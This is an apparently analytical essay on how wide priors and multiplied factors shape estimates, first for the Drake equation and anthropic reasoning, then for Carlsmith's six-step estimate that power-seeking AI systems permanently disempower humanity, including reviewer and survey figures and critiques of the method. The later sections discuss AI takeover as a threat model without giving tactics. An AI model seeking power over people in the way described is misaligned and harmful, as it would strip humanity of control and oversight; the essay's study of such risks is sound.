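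Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and either every ticket wins or only one does. If you choose a ticket before the draw and it wins, you have excellent evidence that every ticket wins. If a reporter goes looking for a winner and finds one, that isn't evidence for either possibility, because there was going to be a winner in both cases. Whitmire calculates the chance that Earth in particular would develop life, which treats Earth as a ticket chosen before the draw. But nobody had chosen Earth before life began, and we are discussing it because life developed here.

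Whitmire's closest analogy has a related weakness. He supposes that couples conceive within a year with a probability of 0.85 without contraception and 0.01 with it. Given equal priors, there is a 99% chance that your parents weren't using any. The inference is sound because both kinds of couple exist, and most children come from the first kind. But his two hypotheses about abiogenesis each apply to all Earth-like planets, so there is no mix of easy and hard planets in which we more likely came from an easy one. He also offers a version in which conception is easy or hard for everyone, but it needs the same disputed step.

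Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive the selection effect without treating our existence as certain, though they don't discuss Whitmire. They imagine an observer called Alice and ask how probable it is both that she exists and that hers is the evidence under analysis. If the universe contains $M$ observers, and each has a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of having exactly her memories, she exists with probability $\epsilon M$. The chance of selecting her from all the observers is $1/M$. The product is

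$$\epsilon M \times \frac{1}{M} = \epsilon$$

for any $M$ of at least 1, and zero if there are no observers. Alice's existence therefore shows that the universe has at least one observer, but it doesn't favour a crowded universe over a nearly empty one. If there are $N$ suitable sites, it counts against a chance per site well below $1/N$ and has little bearing on anything above that.

### Humanity as a count of one

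A lower limit on the chance of life per planet therefore requires knowing how many planets there are. In *Beyond mediocrity* (2023), which Baak and Snoek summarise, Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam tried to derive such a limit from our existence and found that it depended strongly on both the prior and the unknown number of Earth-like planets in the Galaxy.

Baak and Snoek put a lower limit on the product instead. They count humanity as one observed civilization. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is $n$, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-n}$, which is below 5% when $n$ is below 0.051. They therefore take 0.051 as the lower limit at 95% confidence and discard every draw of the Drake factors that gives a smaller $n$. This reduces the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%.

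For the Galaxy it drops only from 48% to 32%. The Galaxy has about one in 67 billion of the stars in the observable universe, so the equivalent limit on $N$ is only $8 \times 10^{-13}$. Many draws lie between that limit and 1, and the limit excludes none of them.

Baak and Snoek say that their results depend on accepting Whitmire's argument, but the results require much less. Their expression for the chance of at least one civilization is nearly the same as the one Brewer and colleagues reach while allowing fully for the selection effect. Someone who rejects Whitmire's argument can still agree that a universe with an expected $10^{-30}$ civilizations would probably have had nobody in it.

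Using the limit as a hard cut is crude, because it keeps a draw with $n$ at 0.06 at full weight but discards one at 0.05. Bayes' rule would weight each draw by $1-e^{-n}$. This gives a 0.7% chance that $n$ is below 1 (own calculation), so the shortcut weakens their conclusion.

Their choice of the observable universe is a more serious problem. They reject a limit based on the Galaxy alone because the number of civilizations depends on all the available stars. But that reasoning also applies to stars beyond the observable universe, whose edge is only the distance from which light has had time to reach us. Space probably continues well beyond it and may be infinite. If space contains $10^{20}$ regions as large as the one we can see, observers could arise somewhere even if each region had only a tiny chance of producing any. The same cut would then leave a 21% chance that we are alone in our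 region (own calculation). In an infinite universe with similar conditions throughout, observers exist somewhere for any $f_l$ above zero, so the limit disappears.

The 2.4% therefore depends on an assumption about the size of the universe that has nothing to do with chemistry.

### Counting observers

The self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers like us, leads to a result much like Whitmire's. The number of planets on which someone like us could have appeared is proportional to $f_l$, so the assumption multiplies the prior by $f_l$. This cancels the $1/f_l$ in the log-uniform prior, as in Olson's calculation for expanding civilizations, and leaves a uniform prior on $f_l$, however low the original prior's lower limit was.

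The table compares three ways of treating our existence, using a log-uniform prior on $f_l$ from $10^{-100}$ to 1 and the 2018 priors on the other factors (own calculation).

| What our existence counts as evidence for | $f_l$ below 0.01 | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the universe is infinite | 98% | 87% |
| At least one civilization in the observable universe | 86% | 7% |
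| Many observers (self-indication) | 1% | practically 0 |

The prior and the evidence are the same in every row, so anyone with a wide prior on $f_l$ has to decide how to reason from their own existence before they can say whether we are alone.

Brewer and colleagues reject self-indication because it makes armchair reasoning too powerful. They imagine that Alice has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. With a log-uniform prior, she could be 99.9% confident from her existence alone that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem.

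The main rival, the self-sampling assumption, treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, so it doesn't favor a hypothesis for implying a larger population. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a relevant observer. Olson sees avoiding this choice as an advantage of self-indication. Brewer and colleagues, whose method includes a self-sampling step, answer that the choice doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question.

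Self-indication also doesn't explain why we see no other civilizations. If it raises $f_l$ to ordinary values, a later factor must be small instead, which is how Olson and Ord arrived at their pessimism about young civilizations.

### Observations that could settle the matter

Evidence from other planets avoids most of this dispute, because we didn't have to find life on any of them. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, used a log-uniform prior on the rate to compare three kinds of new evidence: an even earlier date for life on Earth, an upper limit on the rate from laboratory experiments, and a survey of Earth-like planets around other stars. They concluded that a survey would be the most direct way to measure the rate. They also found that an earlier date would add almost nothing if experiments had already shown the rate to be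 low enough.

If astronomers examine $N$ planets and find life on $M$ of them, the likelihood in Chen and Kipping's model is

$$\binom{N}{M} f_l^{\,M} (1-f_l)^{N-M}$$

When $M$ is zero, this is $(1-f_l)^N$, which is close to 1 for any $f_l$ well below $1/N$. Under the log-uniform prior that extends down to $10^{-100}$, finding a hundred lifeless planets would therefore raise the chance that we are alone in the observable universe only from 87% to 88%. Under the prior of Sandberg and colleagues, a single lifeless planet would raise it from 39% to about 78%, because it would rule out nearly all of the half of the prior in which life is almost universal (own calculation).

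In practice, no single planet could be this decisive. Chen and Kipping assume that each planet in the survey has been like Earth for about five billion years and that observers can tell for certain whether it has life. But a planet with life may look lifeless because its organisms leave no trace in the atmosphere.

A second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence. If astronomers chose one planet in advance and found life on it, the likelihood would be $f_l$. Whitmire wanted to do this calculation for Earth, and here it would be legitimate. The log-uniform prior would give a uniform posterior, with a 99% chance that $f_l$ is above 0.01. With the prior of Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would fall below one in 100,000 (own calculation).

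Spiegel and Turner suggest that the second origin could be on another planet or on Earth itself, in organisms unrelated to the rest of life. Life on Mars would be less certain to have a separate origin, since rocks can carry microbes between neighbouring planets. The estimate would also depend on how many planets were searched. Finding life on one planet among a million would suggest an $f_l$ of around one in a million, which would still rule out the very low values.

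Even this discovery might not persuade everyone. Under a log-uniform prior down to $10^{-100}$, the chance of finding life on a given planet is 1 in 230. If an instrument mistakenly reported life on 1% of lifeless planets, a single report would have only a 30% chance of being correct. With the lower limit of $10^{-100{,}000}$ that some defenders of the 2018 paper propose, the chance of finding life is 1 in 230,000, and the report would almost certainly be a mistake (own calculation). Someone with this prior would need an extremely reliable detection or several independent ones to be persuaded.

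## Whether takeover estimates shrink in the same way

Carlsmith's takeover estimate and the Drake equation are both products of uncertain factors. A wide prior on one factor of the Drake equation can make it plausible that we are alone in the observable universe, but a wide prior on one step of Carlsmith's estimate is much less able to make the risk of takeover negligible. A takeover is a single event, and the probability of a single event depends on the mean of the distribution and much less on its lower tail. For this reason, an argument that a health economist made in 2022, using the method of Sandberg and colleagues to reach something close to the conclusion that the risk is negligible, mostly fails.

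### Carlsmith's estimate and its reviewers

Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The table gives his probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps happen, alongside his reviewers' answers.

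| Step | Carlsmith (2021) | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
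| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |

His six probabilities multiply to

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass one of the steps. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he wrote that his probabilities had shifted, and he raised the overall figure to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the six steps. Now treating the first step as certain and keeping his original numbers for the rest would give 7.9% (own calculation).

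He also checked whether the result depended on the number of steps. A three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, again gave about 5%, although he admits he was already used to the original numbers.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for, commissioned reviews of the report, and 12 of the published ones included probabilities. The reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. (The table leaves out one reviewer who merged several steps and one whose answers were ambiguous.)

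Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. They were more confident than Carlsmith that such systems would exist and that safe ones would be hard to build, but they gave the disempowerment step only a 5% chance. Their median answers for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, while their median answer for the whole chain was 1%. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because he found their written arguments unpersuasive and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last step, which he thought was largely a question of ethics.

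Eli Lifland, whose own answers multiply to 30%, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem may bias everyone's estimates downward. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, another reviewer, had a similar concern. With six steps at 60% each, the risk is 4.7% if all six have to go wrong for a catastrophe, but 95.3% if all six have to go right for safety (own calculation).

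### More recent estimates

Many publicly quoted figures are direct guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". A direct guess doesn't depend on a prior for any one factor, but readers who disagree with it can't tell which assumption to dispute. The people on the list may also have different events in mind.

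Chains are still in use, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses one from 2026, and Murray and colleagues combine elicited factors for the narrower risk of cyberattacks. Another forecaster assigned probabilities to 11 claims that bear on whether AI will be catastrophic and calculated a risk of about 37.5% from them. This seemed far too high to the forecaster, who corrected for various biases and for considerations that the model left out, and got 3.38%. A year later the estimate was about 17%. The original correction cut the probability to less than a tenth of its calculated value, which is a larger proportional reduction than all 11 claims together had produced (own calculation).

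### Recombining 42 sets of answers

The health economist wrote the 2022 essay for a competition by the Future Fund, a foundation that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would substantially change its plans.

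For the essay, 42 readers of blogs and forums that discuss AI risk answered questions based on Carlsmith's chain. The questions took the invention of AGI as given, had no deadline for the catastrophe, and included an extra step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause one. Multiplying the average answers for each step together gave a risk of 18.7%.

The economist argued that this ignores how uncertain each step is, and so recombined the survey answers at random 5,000 times, as Sandberg and colleagues had done with published guesses about aliens. About half of the resulting chains had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline average for all 5,000 was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original figure.

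Takeover estimates may shrink in the same way because a high factor can't offset a very low one in a product of probabilities. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, but lowering one to 10% and raising another to 100% gives 1.3%. People who picture a typical value for each step overlook how often at least one of the six will be low. If each step's probability independently had a 15% chance of being below 10%, there would be a 62% chance of at least one such step (own calculation).

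The pattern held in several checks. When the chains used estimates from only the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, 35% to 40% of the results were still below 3%. Adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers gave a similar share. Merging steps that might overlap made very low results rarer but didn't eliminate them. When the economist varied each of Carlsmith's probabilities by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's original estimate, so the low results came from wide disagreement about the steps and not from a programming mistake.

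If the survey answers represent the possible values of each step, the economist is right that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But the probability that the risk is below a threshold is different from the probability of a catastrophe.

### The average over possible worlds

A commenter who worked at the foundation objected to the 1.6%. If we don't know which of several possible worlds we live in, we should bet on a single event using the ordinary average of its probabilities in those worlds.

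He gave an example with two coin flips. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, we flip a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time, and if it lands tails, we flip one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip is heads is 50%, the ordinary average of 99% and 1%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 9.9%. Tails would also get 9.9% by this method, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

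This example doesn't quite apply to the essay, which used the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each of $n$ probabilities into odds $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the odds, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability. The odds in the example are 99 and 1/99, which multiply to 1, so this method also gives 50%.

The commenter gave another example that avoids this problem. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays 80 dollars if we win and costs 20 if we lose. The ordinary average is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = 5 dollars on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%, at which the bet would seem to lose about 11 dollars (own calculation), so someone who used it would turn down a good bet.

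The survey results show the same error. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the 5,000 chains is about 9.6%.

Averaging can come before the multiplication or after it, and the next table gives the survey's result for each order.

| Type of average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply random answers, then average |
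|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |

With the ordinary mean, averaging before or after multiplying makes almost no difference, and gaps in the survey data probably explain the small difference that remains. The estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% only with the geometric mean of odds, because that mean gives a different result when taken after the multiplication.

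A two-step example shows why. If half of the respondents give each step 90% and the other half give each step 10%, both the ordinary average and the geometric mean of odds put each step at 50%, so the product is 25%. Pairing every answer for the first step with every answer for the second gives four equally likely chains, at 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their ordinary average is still 25%, but their geometric mean of odds is 12.5% (own calculation).

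### When geometric averaging makes sense

The economist replied that both averages were defensible, that the preference for the geometric one was weak, and that the distribution mattered more than any average. The essay compares relying on an average to stocking a shop with trousers that nobody would buy because they have 1.97 legs, the average number per person.

There is also a good case for using the geometric mean of odds to combine forecasts from several people. In two large empirical comparisons, it did better than the ordinary mean of the probabilities. It also responds consistently to evidence. Suppose two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%, so their odds are 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of the odds is 1/3, or 25%. Then both see evidence that triples the odds, which raises their forecasts to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of the odds also triples, to 1, or 50%. The ordinary mean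 rises from 30% to 50%, but tripling the odds of a 30% forecast gives 56% (own calculation).

Geometric averaging can raise an estimate as well as lower it. For the midpoints of Hinton's and Amodei's ranges in the list from Axios, along with Musk's 20% and Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the ordinary mean is 38%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 76% (own calculation). The second figure is so much higher because Yampolskiy's estimate is equivalent to odds of 9,999 to 1, which greatly increase the geometric mean.

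Very low estimates affect the geometric mean just as strongly. For Carlsmith's 12 reviewers, the ordinary mean is about 17%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.3%. Leaving out the two lowest reviewers raises the ordinary mean only to 20%, but it raises the geometric mean to about 7% (own calculation). Leaving out the lowest tenth of the survey answers similarly raised the economist's result from 1.6% to about 7%. The essay also replaced any answer of 0% with 1%, since a zero would have made the geometric mean zero. Entering these answers as 0.01% instead would have lowered the 1.6% by about a tenth (own calculation).

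Even people who favour geometric averaging for forecasts recommend the ordinary mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another. The 5,000 chains are much more like such models than like forecasts. Most combine answers from several respondents, so they aren't any one person's forecast, and the essay describes them as worlds we might live in. Someone who wants to pool the respondents geometrically could do it for each step, which gives 18.7%, or for each respondent's complete chain, which gives about 2.3%. The case for geometric pooling doesn't determine which to use.

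### Thresholds and means

The same lower tail can determine whether we are probably alone in the Galaxy but have little effect on the probability of a takeover. We are probably alone if most of the distribution for N lies below 1. Moving probability from above 1 to below it raises the probability that we are alone by the full amount moved, however small the new values of N are.

For a single event with an unknown chance, the overall probability is the mean of that chance. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, an assumption that correlation between the steps can break, the mean of the product is also the product of the means:

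$$P(\text{event}) = E[p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2] \cdots E[p_n]$$

Here $p_i$ is the unknown chance of step $i$, given the earlier steps, and $E$ is the mean over its prior. An estimator who uses only the mean for each step therefore gets the same mean for the product as one who uses the full distributions. This is why the mean in the nine-factor toy model stayed at 100 civilizations when distributions replaced the point estimates.

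Very low values can still reduce a mean, but only by taking weight from larger values. Suppose we give a step a 50% chance, then become 10% confident that it is practically impossible. The mean falls to 45%, whether "practically impossible" means one in a trillion or one in $10^{100}$. The geometric mean of odds would give about 6% in the first case and practically zero in the second (own calculation).

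The next table applies this to Carlsmith's fifth step, in which damage grows into the disempowerment of humanity. We keep his other five probabilities, which multiply to about 0.128, and change only the prior on that step. We calculated all values ourselves.

| Prior on step 5 | Probability of catastrophe | Chance that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 40% | 5.1% | 0 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 6.4% | 1% |
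| Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 1.9% | 30% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-6}$ to 1 | 0.93% | 65% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-12}$ to 1 | 0.46% | 82% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-100}$ to 1 | 0.06% | 98% |

Replacing the uniform prior with a log-uniform one divides the estimate by about 3.5 if the new prior spans three powers of ten, and by about 7 if it spans six. The mean of a log-uniform prior over $k$ powers of ten below 1 is about $0.43/k$, so doubling $k$ only halves the estimate.

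A prior with a lower limit of $10^{-100}$ would still make the estimate about 115 times smaller than the uniform prior does. But such a wide prior for disempowerment would need a justification. For abiogenesis, the justification was that the number of required parts might appear in the exponent. None of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a similar argument for disempowerment, although one put the third step at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%.

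Changing the prior on every step at once also has a large effect. The product of six uniform priors has a mean of 1.6%, while the product of six log-uniform priors over three powers of ten has a mean of about one in 110,000, 1,700 times smaller (own calculation). However, log-uniform priors on yes-or-no steps fail the test of the opposite statement, which is a reason for caution.

In the Drake equation, the effect of narrowing the prior on the rate of abiogenesis depends on the question. With the prior of Sandberg and colleagues, the probability that a particular habitable planet has life is the mean of $f_l$, which is 50%. If the standard deviation for the rate of abiogenesis were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the probability would be 52% (own calculation). The same change lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 39% to 0.8%.

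### A million chances

The prior becomes decisive again when an event has many opportunities to happen. If each of $M$ independent chances has the same unknown probability $p$, the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

This is close to 0 when $p$ is well below $1/M$ and close to 1 when $p$ is well above it. The mean of the total is therefore roughly the prior probability that $p$ exceeds the threshold $1/M$, even though the question is still whether a single event will happen.

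With a million chances, each with probability $p$, and a log-uniform prior on $p$ from $10^{-12}$ to 1, the total risk is 52%. It is close to one half because half of the prior's twelve powers of ten lie above one in a million. A uniform prior on $p$ gives a total risk of 99.9999%. Lowering the log-uniform prior's lower limit to $10^{-24}$ reduces the risk to 26%, and lowering it to $10^{-100}$ reduces it to 6% (own calculation).

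The effect is largest on the probability that nothing happens, which is one in a million under the uniform prior and 48% under the first log-uniform one. Switching between these two priors changes the odds of the event by a factor of 27 when it has one opportunity to happen, and by a factor of about 900,000 when it has a million (own calculation). The formula for $f_l$ has the same structure, with a huge number of opportunities for the right molecules to meet.

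Parts of a takeover estimate could have this structure too. Carlsmith's fourth step concerns whether *some* deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways, and there could be many deployed systems. He avoids the problem by giving one probability, 65%, for all of them together. Someone who instead started from the chance that a single system does this and multiplied it by the number of systems would need a prior on that chance, and the prior could decide the result.

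The economist's chain assumes only one AGI, a limitation the essay acknowledges. If each new AGI carried an independent 1.6% risk, the total risk would reach 50% after 43 of them (own calculation).

However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one system would tend to fail in the same situations, and a safeguard that works on one copy would often work on the others. A million copies might therefore amount to only a hundred independent chances. With the log-uniform prior from $10^{-12}$ to 1, a hundred chances give a total risk of 19% (own calculation), so the estimate also depends on how many chances are independent.

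### Using the spread to choose what to investigate

The economist's strongest point is that a distribution can affect decisions even when it doesn't change the overall probability. Suppose a homeowner thinks the chance of an electrical fire is 10% each year. Then a builder explains that one careless electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those houses have a 50% risk while the others have a 1% risk. The homeowner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it.

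Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 5 would prevent it. If the risk is known to be 10%, the precaution is worthwhile because the expected loss without it is 10. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the mean is still 10%, but someone who first finds out which it is can skip the precaution when the risk is 1%. This lowers the average cost from 5 to 3, so finding out is worth up to 2 units (own calculation).

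The economist compared simulated chains with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35% to see which answers separated them best. For a takeover by AI that nobody controls, the best candidate was the step in which a power-seeking AI becomes able to disempower humanity. The experts and the other respondents also disagreed most about this step. The experts put the chance that humanity would fail to contain such a system at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. The economist concluded that we would learn more about the size of the risk from research on containment than from research on any other step.

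However, a ranking of steps by their spread can depend on very few people. If we treat the steps as independent, the third and fifth account for 84% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk among the ten reviewers in the first table. Without the most sceptical reviewer, the first and fourth steps contribute the most, together accounting for 59% (own calculation).

A survey that collects one number per step also can't show what kind of uncertainty each number reflects. One respondent might say 50% because the outcome really could go either way. Another might say 50% because the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless, and nobody knows which. The mean is the same for both, but research might settle only the second kind of uncertainty. The finding that half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3% therefore depends on treating disagreement between people as if it were a fact about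 the world.

The commenter from the foundation added that the spread doesn't show which risks people can change. Suppose a quarter of experts think safe AI is easy to build, and the rest think it is nearly impossible. If the difficulty is a fixed technical fact, more safety work may achieve little in either case. But the difficulty might depend on who builds AGI, since well-funded developers could afford a safety team and others might build it without one. Then policies that affect who can build AGI could make the easy case more likely, even though the survey answers would be the same as if the difficulty were fixed.

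## Whether the steps can be multiplied as if separate

In the economist's survey, the ordinary mean came out almost the same whether one averaged the answers before multiplying or afterwards. That happened only because the simulation drew each step separately. For any two uncertain factors $X$ and $Y$,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance is the mean of $(X-E[X])(Y-E[Y])$. It is positive if the two factors tend to be above their means at the same time and below them at the same time, and the mean of the product is then higher than it would be if the factors were drawn independently. If two factors share a cause, so that both are 0.1 or both are 0.9, the covariance is 0.16, which is the difference between the 0.25 and the 0.41 calculated earlier.

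The gap widens as the chain gets longer. Suppose a chain has six steps, and the chance of each has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. If the six chances are independent, the mean of the product is $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%. If they are all equal to one unknown chance $p$, the mean is

$$\int_0^1 p^6\,dp = \frac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

which is nine times as high, although the prior on each step is the same (own calculation).

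An estimator who enters only one number per step can still get the 14%. The first step has a 1/2 chance of success. If it succeeds, high values of $p$ become more probable, so the second step has a 2/3 chance. The later steps have chances of 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, and the six numbers multiply to 1/7. Correct conditional probabilities therefore already account for the correlation, but they must rise towards 1 as the chain goes on. An estimator who enters 50% for all six steps leaves out the evidence about $p$ from the earlier successes.

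Correlation can also lower the result. If companies hesitate to deploy AI systems that look dangerous, a high chance at one step goes with a low chance at another. In the extreme case, where each chance is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second is always one minus the first, the mean product is 1/6, compared with 1/4 if the two were independent (own calculation).

### Two forecasters, six steps

A reader of the economist's essay illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters whom we trust equally. One gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and the other gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for the first forecaster and 94% for the second.

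| Treatment of the answers | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each forecaster's six answers together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Mix the answers step by step | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The reader calculated the top row, and we calculated the bottom row. The 2.6% is the average of the two answers for each step, 54.5%, raised to the sixth power. Mixing the forecasters' answers produces 64 equally likely chains. Only one uses the 99% at every step, and 50 use between two and four answers from each forecaster.

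Those 50 chains seem implausible. Two people who disagree this much at every step probably disagree about something more basic, such as how quickly AI systems will improve or how competent governments are. If the second forecaster turned out to be badly wrong about the first step, we would trust him less on the other five, but a program that mixes the answers can't make that adjustment. Keeping each forecaster's answers together, however, assumes that one of the two is right about everything. Even a 10% weight on that assumption, with 90% on the mixture, raises the total to 7%, nearly three times the mixture's 2.6% (own calculation).

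### The same check on the survey

Another reader suggested a way to find out how much this affected the economist's result. The economist followed the suggestion and compared the distribution from multiplying each respondent's own answers with the distribution from multiplying answers taken from different respondents. If people's answers to the different questions were unrelated, the two distributions would be the same.

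| Treatment of the answers | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Recombine answers at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The answers were clearly correlated, and recombining them lowered the ordinary mean by nearly half. Some respondents skipped questions, so the two rows use slightly different data, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost eight percentage points.

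The drop from 17.3% to 1.6% is a factor of about 11. Recombining first divides the estimate by 1.8, and the geometric mean then divides it by 6. In the other order, the geometric mean divides it by 7.5 and recombining by 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, recombination accounts for between 15% and 25% of the drop, and the choice of average accounts for the rest (own calculation). The economist thought the correlation was too small to invalidate the approach, since the estimates were already uncertain by an order of magnitude. That is fair for the 1.6% estimate, but correlation matters more for someone who accepts the case for the ordinary mean, because it moves the estimate from about 10% to about 17%.

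Whether to keep the correlation depends on where it comes from. If it reflects how the world works, for example because one underlying difficulty makes several steps more likely, recombining different people's answers discards information. If it only reflects temperament, with cheerful people choosing low numbers throughout, the case for recombining is stronger. The survey answers are not enough to distinguish the two. Recombining also doesn't create new evidence. Forty-two complete sets of six answers allow about 5.5 billion different chains (own calculation), but these still contain the opinions of only 42 people.

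### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, thinks people should stop making estimates by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. The main example in Arbital's encyclopedia article *Multiple stage fallacy*, which quotes him, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early free-for-all to an endgame at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

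By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Arbital faults Silver for saying that a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times would still have only an even chance in each remaining stage. It doesn't object to his low estimate in August, when many people would have agreed with it.

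The uniform prior on a shared chance does much better here. It gives Trump a 14% chance in advance. After four successes, it gives him a 5/6 × 6/7, or 71%, chance of passing both remaining stages (own calculation). This figure is so close to the market's partly by luck, since bettors in March could also see polls and delegate counts.

Silver knew that later probabilities should be conditional on earlier ones. Arbital suggests that knowing the rule isn't enough, because people who only imagine a surprising success don't change their minds as much as people who see one. People also prefer to assign probabilities near the middle of the scale, so an estimator can push almost any product towards zero by listing more stages, and a sceptic has a motive to do so. A listed stage may also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never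 had to pass the sixth stage.

People who have learned to distrust overconfidence may be especially prone to the error. A market price of 75% in March might have meant an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and then a 90% chance of winning at the convention. Someone trying to be modest about politics would have thought both numbers rash.

### Soares's objections to Carlsmith

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applies the same criticism to takeover. If an estimator tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of $n$ steps, the product will be around $1/2^n$. That is 1.6% for Carlsmith's six-step version and 12.5% for his three-step version. Carlsmith's answer of 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from the format.

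If splitting the argument into more steps lowered the total, halving the number of steps should have raised it about eightfold. Carlsmith's total stayed at 5%, but this is weak evidence against the effect because he was already used to the original numbers.

Soares tried both versions himself and got 77% with three steps (85%, 95% and 95%) and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to raise the later probabilities enough. The difference is small compared with the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than how to multiply.

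His second objection is that Carlsmith's steps leave out some routes to the same disaster. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though it doesn't look attractive to use, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith replied that he doubted such cases made up more than half of the risk. Counting systems built without strong incentives does indeed add little to the total. Carlsmith gives strong incentives an 80% chance. If people would build the systems anyway in half of the remaining cases, that step rises to 90% and the total from 5.1% to 5.8% (own calculation).

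Soares also wants estimators to write a chain for the opposite outcome. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and are competent at it. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise useful but pointed out that survival may not require all three conditions. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, for example. A chain for survival can therefore leave out routes to its outcome, as a chain for disaster can. If humanity had even a 30% chance of surviving without all three conditions, the overall chance would be 46% (own calculation).

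### Why people still list the steps

The product rule for conditional probabilities is a theorem, so multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the correct total however many steps there are. The dispute is over whether people estimate the total more accurately by working through the steps or by guessing it directly.

Carlsmith argues that some claims require many things to happen, such as the prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. It would be silly to call it a trick to list these events separately, as if that only made the prediction look improbable. In a discussion of an earlier version of his report, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he warned that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it requires. He thinks a good chain follows the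 real structure of the problem. If one cause makes several steps more likely, the estimator should make that cause its own step.

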